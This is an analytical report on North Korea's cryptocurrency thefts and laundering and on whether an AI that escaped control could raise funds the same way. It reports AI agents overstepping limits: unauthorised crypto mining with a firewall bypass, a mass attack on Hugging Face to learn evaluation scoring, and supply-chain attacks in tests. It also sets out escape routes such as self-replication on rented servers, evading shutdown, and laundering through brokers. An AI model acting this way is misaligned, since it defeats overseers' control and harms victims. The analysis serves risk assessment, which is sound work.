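| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Value when stolen | $6.43 billion | $6.43 billion |
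| Frozen | −$2.85 billion | −$2.85 billion |
| Fall in prices to late November | −$0.85 billion | −$0.67 billion |
| Laundering costs (assumed) | −$0.82 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| Left for North Korea | $1.91 billion | $2.76 billion |

North Korea would keep between 30% and 43% of the $6.3 billion headline figure. Bloomberg's estimate of $3.6 billion, published in The Straits Times, is higher because it subtracts only the frozen funds. TRM's figure of about $2.4 billion that no issuer could freeze is closer, but it is lower because it dates from the day after the theft and covers only 420,000 ether and the bitcoin, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. It therefore leaves out the ether that the hackers later got by swapping other stolen coins.

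Nearly all of this money was still in cryptocurrency in late November. On 20 November, wallets linked to the theft held $2.35 billion, roughly half a billion dollars less than the calculation gives before laundering costs. That difference is a rough ceiling on how much the launderers could have turned into cash, since it also includes coins they had mixed and money they had lost on swaps. The ceiling would not hold if brokers had already paid for coins that were still in those wallets. The Block reports that Elliptic thought the amount turned into cash was very small.

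The Hacker News reports that Chainalysis found North Korean laundering typically takes about 45 days, with conversion to ordinary money starting around day 20. The Binance hackers began moving their ether on day 19, which fits that pattern, and on the same schedule they would finish around 13 December. But they may take longer, because they have more to sell than the Bybit hackers, who may have needed seven months to cash out.

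A 10% change in the prices of ether and bitcoin would raise or lower the final amount by about $215 million, and each extra 10% that brokers take would reduce it by around $280 million. If prices returned to their level on the day of the theft, North Korea would gain about $670 million.

The same method gives a very rough estimate for all the thefts TRM counts. The other 99 come to $6.4 billion. If companies and governments froze 5% of that and laundering cost between 5% and 30% of the rest, North Korea would have kept $4.3 billion to $5.8 billion. With the Binance money, the total would be between $6 billion and $9 billion, or about half to two-thirds of the $12.8 billion TRM counts as stolen. This ignores price changes between each earlier theft and the sale of the coins, which could have raised or lowered the total.

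### How large is that for North Korea?

Reuters puts the Binance theft at about a sixth of North Korea's annual output, while Bloomberg puts it at nearly 20%. These fractions imply outputs of $38 billion and $32 billion, respectively. The share left after freezes, price falls and laundering would be between 5% and 9%.

Foreign currency is a better comparison than output. Most of what North Koreans produce is food, housing, coal and services that they use themselves, and the government cannot buy foreign machinery with them. Foreign currency is much scarcer. The MSMT says that cryptocurrency thefts supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, according to Protos. The team counted $1.19 billion of thefts that year, which implies total foreign currency of about $3.6 billion. The Binance money would eventually add the equivalent of 53% to 77% of that total.

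Recorded trade is smaller still. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, put North Korea's 2024 exports at about $360 million and its imports at about $2.3 billion. The Binance money could therefore pay for ten to fourteen months of recorded imports. Ari Redbord of TRM told Reuters that cashing out even a fraction of the stolen money would be a windfall. A tenth of it would exceed a year and a half of recorded exports.

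In 2024 North Korea's recorded imports exceeded its recorded exports by almost $2 billion. Thefts and IT workers' wages together brought in between $1.5 billion and $2 billion before costs, which would have been nearly enough to cover the gap. But the trade figures leave out smuggling and arms sales, so theft didn't necessarily fill it.

Arms sales to Russia are the main rival to cryptocurrency theft as a source of income. Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in 2024 that North Korea had sold Russia between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion of weapons since the invasion of Ukraine. Russia has probably paid partly in oil, food and military technology, which are useful but can't be spent elsewhere. Bloomberg's claim that cryptocurrency now dwarfs trade with China is fair for recorded exports, but its claim that cryptocurrency also dwarfs the military relationship with Russia is doubtful,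 because the range for the Binance money overlaps with Guseinova's range for the arms sales.

### Where does "half" come from?

Officials and journalists often say that cyber theft supplies half of North Korea's foreign currency, or pays for half of its weapons. These are different claims, and there are several versions of them.

Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said in May 2023 that theft and other cyberattacks had funded about half of North Korea's missile programme. The next month she told the Wall Street Journal, more narrowly, that the money supplied half of the foreign currency North Korea used to buy foreign parts for ballistic missiles. Foreign parts are only one of the programme's costs, and North Korea can pay its engineers and steelworkers in its own currency.

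The UN Panel's March 2024 report gives two more figures, each from a government it did not name. One government told the Panel that cyberattacks brought in about 50% of North Korea's foreign currency, and the other said they funded 40% of its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The Panel relayed both figures without publishing a calculation for either, though news reports usually credit them to the United Nations.

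The claim about foreign currency can at least be compared with other figures. The MSMT's total for 2024 was 50% higher than for 2023, according to The Daily Hodl, which implies thefts of about $800 million in 2023. TRM counted $600 million to $700 million. If either figure was half of North Korea's foreign currency, the country earned at most $1.6 billion, which would not have covered its recorded imports. Adding the UN's estimate of IT workers' wages to the thefts raises the implied total to between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion, which is more believable.

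The same adjustment would reconcile "half" with the MSMT's "a third", since thefts alone made up a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, while thefts and IT workers' wages together made up 43% to 56%. So "about half" is reasonable for everything North Korea earns online, but too high for theft alone in an ordinary year. In 2026 theft could supply well over half, depending on how quickly the Binance hackers sell their coins.

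The claims about how much this money contributes to weapons are much weaker. Nobody outside North Korea knows what its weapons programmes cost, so outsiders can't work out what share it funds. Bloomberg says TraderTraitor's revenue "could be funding nearly half" of the banned programmes, but gives no source for that figure. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* more cautiously says that heists and IT work fund weapons "and other priorities", without giving a percentage.

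Better data would still not show what the stolen money buys, because it is pooled with other income. If North Korea earns $1 million from coal, steals another $1 million, and spends half the total on missile parts and half on luxury cars, attributing either purchase to theft is only a matter of bookkeeping. It is more useful to ask what the government would have cut without the stolen money. Adam Farrar, a former US National Security Council official now at Bloomberg Economics, says that nuclear weapons and missiles have always come first, but that there now seems to be enough money for naval vessels and drones too. If he is right, North Korea would have paid for most of its missiles anyway, and the stolen money is mainly strengthening its conventional forces.

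### Sim Hyon Sop, a banker abroad

Stolen money can be useful to North Korea without entering the country, because a government that wants foreign goods needs somebody abroad to pay the seller. Several dozen North Korean bankers abroad make these payments, according to Globes' Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The best documented is Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank.

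A cryptocurrency developer in California paid $216,000 in cryptocurrency to what seemed to be a freelance programmer in Singapore. TRM traced the money to a wallet that Sim controlled. Sim allegedly received more than $24 million from IT-worker schemes, according to SecurityWeek's *US Seeks Forfeiture of $7.74M in Cryptocurrency*.

American charges from April 2023 allege that Sim worked with two cryptocurrency traders, one in China and one in Hong Kong, to spend such money. They took coins, some of them stolen by North Korean hackers, and arranged for front companies in Hong Kong to pay dollars to the sellers of goods that North Korea wanted. Each seller's bank saw an ordinary Hong Kong company paying a bill, so it had no obvious reason to connect the payment with North Korea or a theft.

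According to two indictments, Sim bought communications equipment and a helicopter (a Russian one, according to Globes) with money he managed. According to a third, he once paid more than $800,000 in $100 bills for tobacco, which North Korea uses to make counterfeit cigarettes. Citibank, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo unknowingly handled at least 310 transactions worth about $74 million in one of his schemes.

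That $74 million is from the tobacco case, which covers 2009 to 2019. Much of it therefore moved before North Korea had stolen any cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said North Korean cigarette makers earned nearly $700 million from the tobacco, so North Korea was also investing foreign currency in businesses that earned more of it.

Investigators know this much from Sim's emails and a spreadsheet in which he recorded his transactions, not from tracing coins on a blockchain. They have been unable to arrest him. The United Arab Emirates expelled him in 2022, and the US Treasury says he then moved to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The United States offers $7 million for information about him. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of his activities.

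The attempt to confiscate the money has also been slow. The US Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered* says the government first restrained these funds in connection with Sim's 2023 indictment. According to fnnews (2026), a judge granted forfeiture of only some of them in September 2026 and refused the rest because the government had not reasonably identified the other cryptocurrency addresses. The ruling concerns only these funds, and Sim's criminal charges remain untried.

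### Front companies, Chinese accounts and stablecoins

Sim's employer had run a large payment network for years. In 2020, American prosecutors charged 28 North Koreans and five Chinese citizens with moving at least $2.5 billion for the Foreign Trade Bank through about 250 front companies, according to Gazeta's *EUA acusam Coreia do Norte de lavar dinheiro para escapar de sanções*. The companies were in countries including China, Russia, Libya and Thailand. Prosecutors said part of the money funded the nuclear programme and the rest enriched Kim Jong Un personally.

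That $2.5 billion is about as much as North Korea might keep from Binance, so its bankers have handled sums of this size before, though over several years. At $24 million each, it would take 80 to 115 bankers like Sim to spend the Binance money. The $24 million is only what investigators found, and he may have handled much more.

Chinese intermediaries handle much of the laundering between the hackers and the bankers. TRM Labs calls this network of brokers and underground banks the "Chinese Laundromat". A broker can deposit yuan in a Chinese bank account held in someone else's name, and a North Korean buyer can use that account to pay a Chinese supplier. The money doesn't have to pass through the dollar system, where American sanctions are strongest.

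Smaller overseas bases help North Korea spread its risk. Lee (2026), in *Laos serves as lesser-known hub for North Korea's illicit cyber operations*, reports that North Korean IT workers and financial networks operate in Laos, where analysts say they attract less scrutiny than in the larger bases.

North Korea can pay some sellers directly in stablecoins, which saves it the cost and delay of cashing out. The MSMT reports that it has used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which goes into ammunition. But Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can freeze the tokens if investigators identify the wallet, and most suppliers of specialised goods still want money in a bank account.

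### Where the evidence stops

To prove that a theft paid for a weapon part, investigators would have to link the stolen coins to the broker who bought them, the company that paid for the part, and the factory that used it. The evidence about the coins is often strong. Evidence about the broker usually depends on exchange records or seized messages. Evidence about the company is strong in Sim's case because investigators have his records, but the goods listed in them are mostly not weapon parts. Tying a part to the factory would require evidence from inside North Korea, which governments seldom publish when they have it.

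Stolen funds are hardest to trace when they pass through a broker. A broker who buys coins from hackers, online scammers and IT workers may pay all of them from one pool of cash, so the cash can't be matched to a particular theft. Investigators can show that a broker handled stolen coins and also paid for North Korean purchases, but they can't show that the coins funded the purchases unless someone recorded the connection.

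The closest public link between online earnings and weapons is Ryugyong Technology Company, which employed IT workers and also tried to buy drone parts. It evidently had the income and the motive, but the published evidence does not show which money was meant to pay for the parts.

Barnhart went further, telling Reuters that North Korea's progress with drones is directly tied to the heists and the IT-worker schemes, and that the same system funded the troops, munitions and weapon components North Korea has sent to Russia. He has studied these networks closely and may have seen evidence that he can't publish. But Reuters cites no transaction that supports him, and Russia has been paying North Korea for much of this help. Stolen money may still have paid for materials before the Russian payments arrived.

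## Which parts of this work can AI systems already do?

In tests, AI systems have robbed copies of real smart contracts and taken over a simulated company network without human help. Those tests did not include winning an employee's trust or finding brokers to turn stolen coins into cash, both of which North Korea's hackers rely on. In two other incidents, AI systems broke into a real company and mined cryptocurrency without permission, but in neither case did the AI steal money for its own use.

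The best measurements come from simulations, where researchers can count successes without anyone losing money. Reports of human hackers using AI describe real attacks, but they seldom show how much of the work the AI did. AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, have also acted without permission. Those incidents are the only direct evidence of what agents do when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

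### Finding a flaw and taking the money

Rich targets are easy to find on the public ledger, but finding a way to rob one is harder. Smart contracts are good for testing this skill because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft, let an AI agent try to rob the copy, and measure the result in dollars.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models between them stole a simulated $550 million from copies of 207 of them. But a model's training data may include accounts of old thefts, so later thefts are a fairer test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer contracts and a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes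 a larger test by two university groups. The results in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) give the most reason for scepticism.

| Test | Contracts | The agent's task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 20 exploited after June 2025 | Find the flaw and exploit it, with eight tries | 13 robbed, $3.7 million |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 exploited after mid-February 2026 | Exploit the contract without hints, within six hours | No profit in 110 attempts by five agents |
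| Cheng and colleagues | 12 exploited after January 2026 | Find the flaw and exploit it, with eight tries | All 12 robbed, $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 exploited since 2020 | Exploit a flaw after being told its type and location | 43.7% of the real thief's profit on average, $57.4 million in all |

The results differ so much partly because the tests gave the agents different amounts of help. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, averaged 37.4% of the real thieves' profits when Huang and colleagues told it where to look, but made nothing in Peng and colleagues' test. Xiao and colleagues also gave each agent a million ether or BNB to start with. A real thief can often get starting money through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, but an agent then has to work out the steps for using one. Peng and colleagues' agents often failed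 at such sequences, though the best of them identified 65% of the flaws.

Mythos Preview is also a stronger model than any that Peng and colleagues tested. Anthropic ran that test on its own model, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concludes, from several benchmarks, that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting weaknesses in code. So Peng and colleagues' result is better evidence about early 2026 than about the end of the year.

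Thieves had already robbed every contract in the table, so the agents were searching only contracts that had a flaw to find. Xiao and colleagues tried a more realistic search in October 2025, when they ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth a total of $3,694. Running GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. A real thief found one of the flaws four days later and took about $1,000. Newer models would probably find more. The search included contracts with as little as $1,000 available to trade, so many offered little to steal.

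Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount Anthropic's recent models can steal in simulations has been doubling every 0.7 months. That trend is shaky because a few contracts dominate the totals. In the earlier test, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The Binance theft was worth about 180 times as much as Mythos Preview took from all 12 contracts it exploited.

These tests also cover a kind of theft that North Korea seldom relies on. Xiao and colleagues left out cases involving deception or stolen private keys because they considered these beyond their agent's abilities. An AI could do very well on these tests and still be unable to rob an exchange like Bybit.

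### Breaking into a company's network

The Binance hackers had to move from one employee's computer to others to reach the signing service. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this skill on simulated company networks.

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small network with no defenders. AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts in AISI's next round.

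AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median at 15.4 hours and $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

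The conditions were still easier than in a real attack. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

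But Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Real security teams can also fail, as Binance's did when it caught the June infection but didn't stop the hackers during the nine days before the theft. The test makes it plausible that an AI could do this part of the Binance operation, though it doesn't show how often real defenders would catch the AI.

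AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make public versions of these models refuse to carry out attacks. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would no longer face filters running on the developer's computers, but its training might still make it refuse. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without such filters. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI cautions that they may not match the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

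### Winning trust and learning how payments work

Simulated networks have no employees to deceive, so tests on them provide little evidence about whether an AI could pose as a recruiter for weeks. Most evidence on deception comes from human criminals who use AI.

In June 2025 Lee Seul-gi, a researcher at the South Korean agency KISA, described how two North Korean groups had used ChatGPT to steal cryptocurrency from individuals. According to Numerama's *Votre portefeuille crypto dépasse 200$ ?*, ChatGPT helped them write programs that watched thousands of public addresses for balances above about $200. They also used it to write personalised emails, build fake websites and program a tool that emptied a victim's wallet. In Lee's account, ChatGPT helped with almost every stage of a theft, but people planned the thefts, and they only had to fool victims with an email and a web page.

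A live interview is harder. Some North Korean IT workers use deepfakes to get through one, but the FaceStealer hackers still preferred recordings of real people in late 2026, perhaps partly because a familiar face is more convincing than an invented one. Their choice therefore doesn't prove that AI-generated video is inadequate, but it suggests that experienced criminals had not found a reason to switch. None of this evidence shows an AI keeping up a false identity by itself for months, and an AI could not attend the conferences where the Drift hackers' intermediaries met their victims.

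Once inside, a thief has to learn how the company approves payments. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor is particularly good at this. The nearest evidence of AI systems doing similar work comes from smart contracts, which are payment systems with public rules. In Xiao and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited a flaw in a token called FPC. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for every pool of coins with the same weakness.

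Peng and colleagues' agents often failed because they didn't understand how a contract depended on other contracts. An exchange's rules would be harder to learn from outside, because they are private and depend partly on its staff. But an AI that had broken in could read internal code and messages. The models in the Zero Energy test worked out unfamiliar systems by running experiments and building their own tools. They might be able to work out a signing service this way too, but AISI didn't ask them to move money.

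### Laundering and cashing out

The smart-contract tests include a small part of laundering. Xiao and colleagues counted only the ether or BNB that an agent held at the end, so it had to sell any other tokens it stole. They supplied a program that finds good routes for these swaps. The agents didn't have to hide the coins from tracers or exchange stablecoins before the issuer could freeze them.

AI might not add much to the next stages, because ordinary software can already split and swap the stolen funds. An AI with better judgment could still help, since North Korea's hackers make expensive mistakes. After the KelpDAO theft, they left 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, where the network's Security Council could reach it. TRM Labs found this choice almost inexplicable. A careful program could have moved the money sooner.

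Cashing out depends much more on other people. TRM says Chinese intermediaries did almost all of the later laundering of the KelpDAO money. An AI could write to such brokers and negotiate a price, but it would rely on them to pay what they promised. None of the tests described here measures whether an AI could find reliable brokers or what they would charge it.

### Does North Korea already use AI?

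North Korean hackers use AI, but there is little public evidence that it was important in their largest thefts. Lee specifies the tasks and the two groups involved, neither of which was TraderTraitor. Numerama also reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned several accounts connected with North Korean operators.

The case that TraderTraitor uses AI is mostly inference. Nick Carlsen of TRM told The Straits Times that the group's novel techniques suggest it is making ample use of AI. TRM is more cautious on its own page about the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, where it writes that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Koreans use AI for research and deception, because the attacks have become so precise. But the same hackers have been improving for a decade, and they carried out the Bangladesh Bank and Ronin thefts before ChatGPT existed, so their greater skill could come from experience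 rather than AI.

Such guesses can quickly get repeated as fact. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026*, an entry in an online database of AI incidents, says that North Korean groups' use of AI led to the KelpDAO and Drift thefts. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and offers no evidence of its own.

The AI tool in Binance's account of its theft belonged to the exchange, so it doesn't show that the hackers had AI tools of their own.

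The answer affects how far North Korea's record applies to an outlaw AI. If AI did much of the work in the 2026 thefts, they are partly evidence of what AI can do with human help. If people did nearly all of the work, the thefts show only what an AI would have to match.

### AI agents that acted without permission

The closest known case to an AI earning money for itself happened at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. They then found that the traffic coincided with the agent running code, and saw in its logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

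The agent had used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which is computing work that some blockchains reward with new coins. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks. The report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results.

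This incident shows that an agent can start mining without being told to. It doesn't show that the agent wanted money or could have spent it, because the report gives no amount and doesn't identify who would have received the coins. The account comes entirely from the developers. Mining uses computing power that somebody else pays for, but it is much simpler than robbing an exchange.

In a more serious break-in in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation worked together without permission to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though not for money. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

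Later tests suggest that such behaviour isn't limited to one incident. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks took place in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

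An outlaw AI would also have to keep itself running, perhaps by copying itself to computers its developer didn't control. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* says that in December 2025 AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and had seen no spontaneous harmful behaviour in the models it tested. The Alibaba and Hugging Face incidents show that agents can behave that way outside such experiments, but neither shows an AI running for long without its developer's computers.

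None of these incidents is a documented case of an AI stealing money for itself. This is only weak evidence that no AI has done so, because a blockchain records which key signed a transfer but not whether a person or a program used it.

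## What does the record imply about how much an outlaw AI could raise?

An outlaw AI that stole as well as North Korea's best hackers might have about $2 billion to spend in its first year. One that did only as well as a less skilled North Korean group might get about $4 million. These are rough calculations from North Korea's record, since nobody has documented an AI stealing money for itself. The two estimates differ mostly because we don't know how skilled the AI would be. But an AI would need more than skill, because North Korea's hackers are also backed by a country where no foreign company or police force can switch off their computers.

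### The argument from precedent

At least two works on the dangers of AI use North Korea as a precedent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AI systems working against human interests could steal cryptocurrency and bank money, much as North Korea already steals billions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a sufficiently advanced system might improve on North Korea's methods, copy itself to scattered data centres, and use stolen funds to pay for more ambitious projects. Both make the comparison in a sentence or two, without estimating how much an AI could raise.

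The reasoning behind the comparison seems to be this:

1. North Korea has stolen and kept billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, despite having little access to banks.
2. Its hackers did this with skills that anyone can use over the internet, with or without a state.
3. An outlaw AI could have those skills.
4. It could keep, launder and spend the money about as well as North Korea does.
5. An outlaw AI could therefore raise billions of dollars.

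North Korea's success at stealing cryptocurrency is well established. After freezes and laundering costs, it has probably kept about half to two-thirds of the $12.8 billion that TRM counts as stolen, though it has yet to sell most of the Binance coins.

It is less clear that the thieves could have succeeded without a state. Neither the Bybit nor the Binance theft is known to have required a meeting in person, and the man who robbed Bitfinex in 2016 took about 120,000 bitcoin with no government behind him. But American investigators found his private keys in an online storage account and seized about 94,000 of the bitcoin in 2022. North Korea's thieves are safer from such seizures because foreign investigators can't search computers in Pyongyang that way.

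Nobody has yet shown that one AI system has all the necessary skills. AI systems have taken over simulated company networks, but the tests did not require them to deceive staff for months or find brokers. TRM suspects that North Korea's hackers used AI in the two large thefts of April 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but people still directed the thefts.

The weakest claim is that an AI could keep and spend the money as well as North Korea does. North Korea's ability to do this depends on advantages it has as a country, regardless of how skilled its hackers are.

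### What North Korea has that an AI would lack

North Korea can survive being identified. The FBI named it two days after the Binance theft, and the hackers kept laundering the money. But if a company learned that it was renting servers to an outlaw AI, it could turn them off and copy whatever was stored on them, possibly including private keys.

The stolen money could lead investigators to those servers. An AI that paid its hosting bill with stolen coins would leave a trail on the public ledger from the victim to the hosting company. It would therefore have to launder the coins before paying for the machines it runs on, whereas North Korea's hackers can leave coins untouched for years.

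North Korea also benefits from being able to fail repeatedly. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Suppose each attempt on a large exchange has a 1 in 58 chance of success. North Korea can keep trying until one works. An AI that faced a 1% chance of permanent shutdown after each failed attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding before it was shut down, and at a 5% chance of shutdown this would fall to 26%. Binance's count is a poor measure of the true failure rate, but when most attempts fail, even a small risk of shutdown greatly reduces the chance of eventual success.

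North Korea also has people abroad it can instruct and punish. Bankers like Sim Hyon Sop pay its suppliers, and neighbouring countries have not handed them over to the United States. Foreigners help too. ICIJ found that a Russian money launderer who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. An AI would have to find such people itself, and it would have less power over any who kept the money.

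### What an AI would have that North Korea lacks

An AI could run many copies of itself without recruiting, training or paying anyone, although it would have to buy or steal computing power. These savings would make little difference to a theft like Drift, where the hackers' costs were probably only a few per cent of what they took, but they would matter much more for small targets.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains why. Finding a weakness in a program and writing an attack take skilled work, so human thieves usually ignore programs with few users. Suppose an attack costs *c* to prepare and reaches *n* victims, each of whom loses *v* with probability *p*. The attack is profitable only if *npv* exceeds *c*. If AI cut the preparation cost from $50,000 to $500, a program with one-hundredth as many users would become worth attacking. The paper found that AI models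 could already exploit simple weaknesses in little-used software, though apparently not the most secure systems.

One North Korean group may already have worked this way. The OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI Tools to Steal $12 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, says that relatively unskilled hackers used ChatGPT and other tools to rob more than 2,000 people. The average loss was less than $6,000. At that rate, a thief would need over a million victims to match the Binance theft, so even a very efficient AI would struggle to raise as much through small thefts.

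Speed could help an AI keep more of what it stole, because it could sell more of its stablecoins before the issuers froze them.

An AI may also need to convert less of its cryptocurrency into cash than North Korea does. A government wants machinery and fuel, whose sellers usually expect a bank transfer. An AI's main expense might be computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an AI without a legal identity would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency, and names two services that already accept it for access to AI models. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents servers with bitcoin and copies itself onto them without further human help. The project tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server-rental market, not with a real hosting company.

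*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) calls acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, because people can easily swap it for goods and services. North Korea's dependence on brokers suggests this is too strong, at least for large purchases. Renting a few servers with cryptocurrency is easy, but someone spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power will probably have to sign contracts with companies that ask who the customer is.

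*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that in tests, AI models can do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to rented machines but struggle to pass identity checks. An AI could avoid these checks by breaking into other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, in experiments, AI agents spread along a chain of computers in different places. But the owner of a hacked computer may notice the unusually heavy load, and powerful AI models need far better hardware than most computers have.

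Closing one server would not end the operation if copies of the AI survived elsewhere. Companies also don't always stop an attack quickly. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes unauthorised activity at Hugging Face that lasted several days. But every extra copy would give investigators another chance to find the AI, and since the copies would probably behave similarly, an investigator who learned to recognise one could then look for the rest.

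### Could it hire people or stay hidden?

An AI could pay people to do what it couldn't do itself. North Korea's IT workers found American helpers cheaply, and the Drift hackers used intermediaries to meet their victims. An AI could presumably do the same if it already had some money. But the people it hired could be arrested, and they could cheat an employer that can't take them to court.

An outlaw AI could probably use the same brokers as North Korea. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* reports that Chinese underground bankers also launder money for fentanyl traffickers, Mexican drug cartels and investment scammers, so they evidently don't require customers to have a government behind them. A broker might still demand a larger discount from a customer it had never dealt with, and the AI would be competing with North Korea for the same brokers' time.

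Staying unidentified would help protect the AI's machines but not its stablecoins, because an issuer needs only an address to freeze the tokens there. The law doesn't require a name either. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* reports that Binance's wallet company won its worldwide freezing order against unidentified hackers. About $825 million in USDC is subject to both that order and the American forfeiture case.

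An AI might also raise money without stealing. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider a rogue system with perhaps a hundred to a million times fewer resources than the company that built it. The system itself would still be valuable intellectual property. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists freelance work as one way an AI could fund copies of itself.

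The IT-worker scheme gives a rough idea of what such work could bring in. If 1,000 copies of an AI each earned as much as a member of the leaked North Korean team, they would make $86 million a year. They would need 1,000 convincing identities and, for many jobs, someone to receive a laptop. This would be slower than robbing an exchange, but employers would pay willingly, so nobody would chase the money unless the deception was discovered.

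### Why the largest theft is a poor ceiling

An AI might be able to take more at once than the $6.36 billion stolen from Binance. North Korea's record for a single theft more than doubled in 2025 and more than quadrupled in 2026, so an upper limit based on the Ronin theft at the start of 2025 would have been too low by a factor of ten in less than two years.

North Korea's thefts roughly fit a kind of power law under which a new record is often much larger than the last. If the chance of a theft larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*, half of all new records will be at least twice as large as the old one, and a quarter at least four times as large.

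TRM counts 100 thefts up to the end of October 2026. If the next 40, about as many as in 2026, come from the same distribution, the chance that one of them is the largest yet is 40/140, or 29%. The real chance could be higher because the thefts have been growing, or lower because exchanges will improve their security.

The amount of cryptocurrency in existence limits how much an outlaw AI could steal, but that limit is too high to be useful. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) puts the market at $2.04 trillion after the price falls that followed the theft. The Binance hackers took the equivalent of 0.3% of that. A thief who took a large fraction would also destroy much of its value, since even the Binance theft pushed prices down.

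### A low case and a high case

A more useful ceiling has a separate limit for each stage. Suppose an AI steals *S* dollars in a year and companies freeze a fraction *f* of it. Brokers can convert at most *R* dollars in that year, and laundering costs take a fraction *c* of what they convert. The AI then manages to spend a fraction *u* of the rest before suppliers close its accounts or helpers run off with the money. Its spending in the first year is:

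*u* × (1 − *c*) × the smaller of *S*(1 − *f*) and *R*

The low case assumes the AI steals $12 million in a year, the amount the OECD entry gives for the unskilled North Korean group. The high case assumes it steals as much as North Korea did in the first ten months of 2026. The final step is a guess in both cases, because there is no record of an AI trying to spend stolen money on this scale.

| Limit | Low case | High case | Basis |
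|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen in a year | $12 million | $7.4 billion | North Korean thefts |
| Frozen | 4% | 44% | Bybit and Binance |
| Left after freezes | $11.5 million | $4.1 billion | |
| Most that brokers can convert | $210 million a month | $210 million a month | Apparent pace after Bybit, $7 million a day |
| Converted in the first year | $11.5 million | $2.6 billion | |
| Left after laundering costs | $8.1 million | $2.4 billion | Assumed costs of 30% and 5% |
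| Spent in the first year | $4.0 million | $2.2 billion | Guesses of one-half and nine-tenths |

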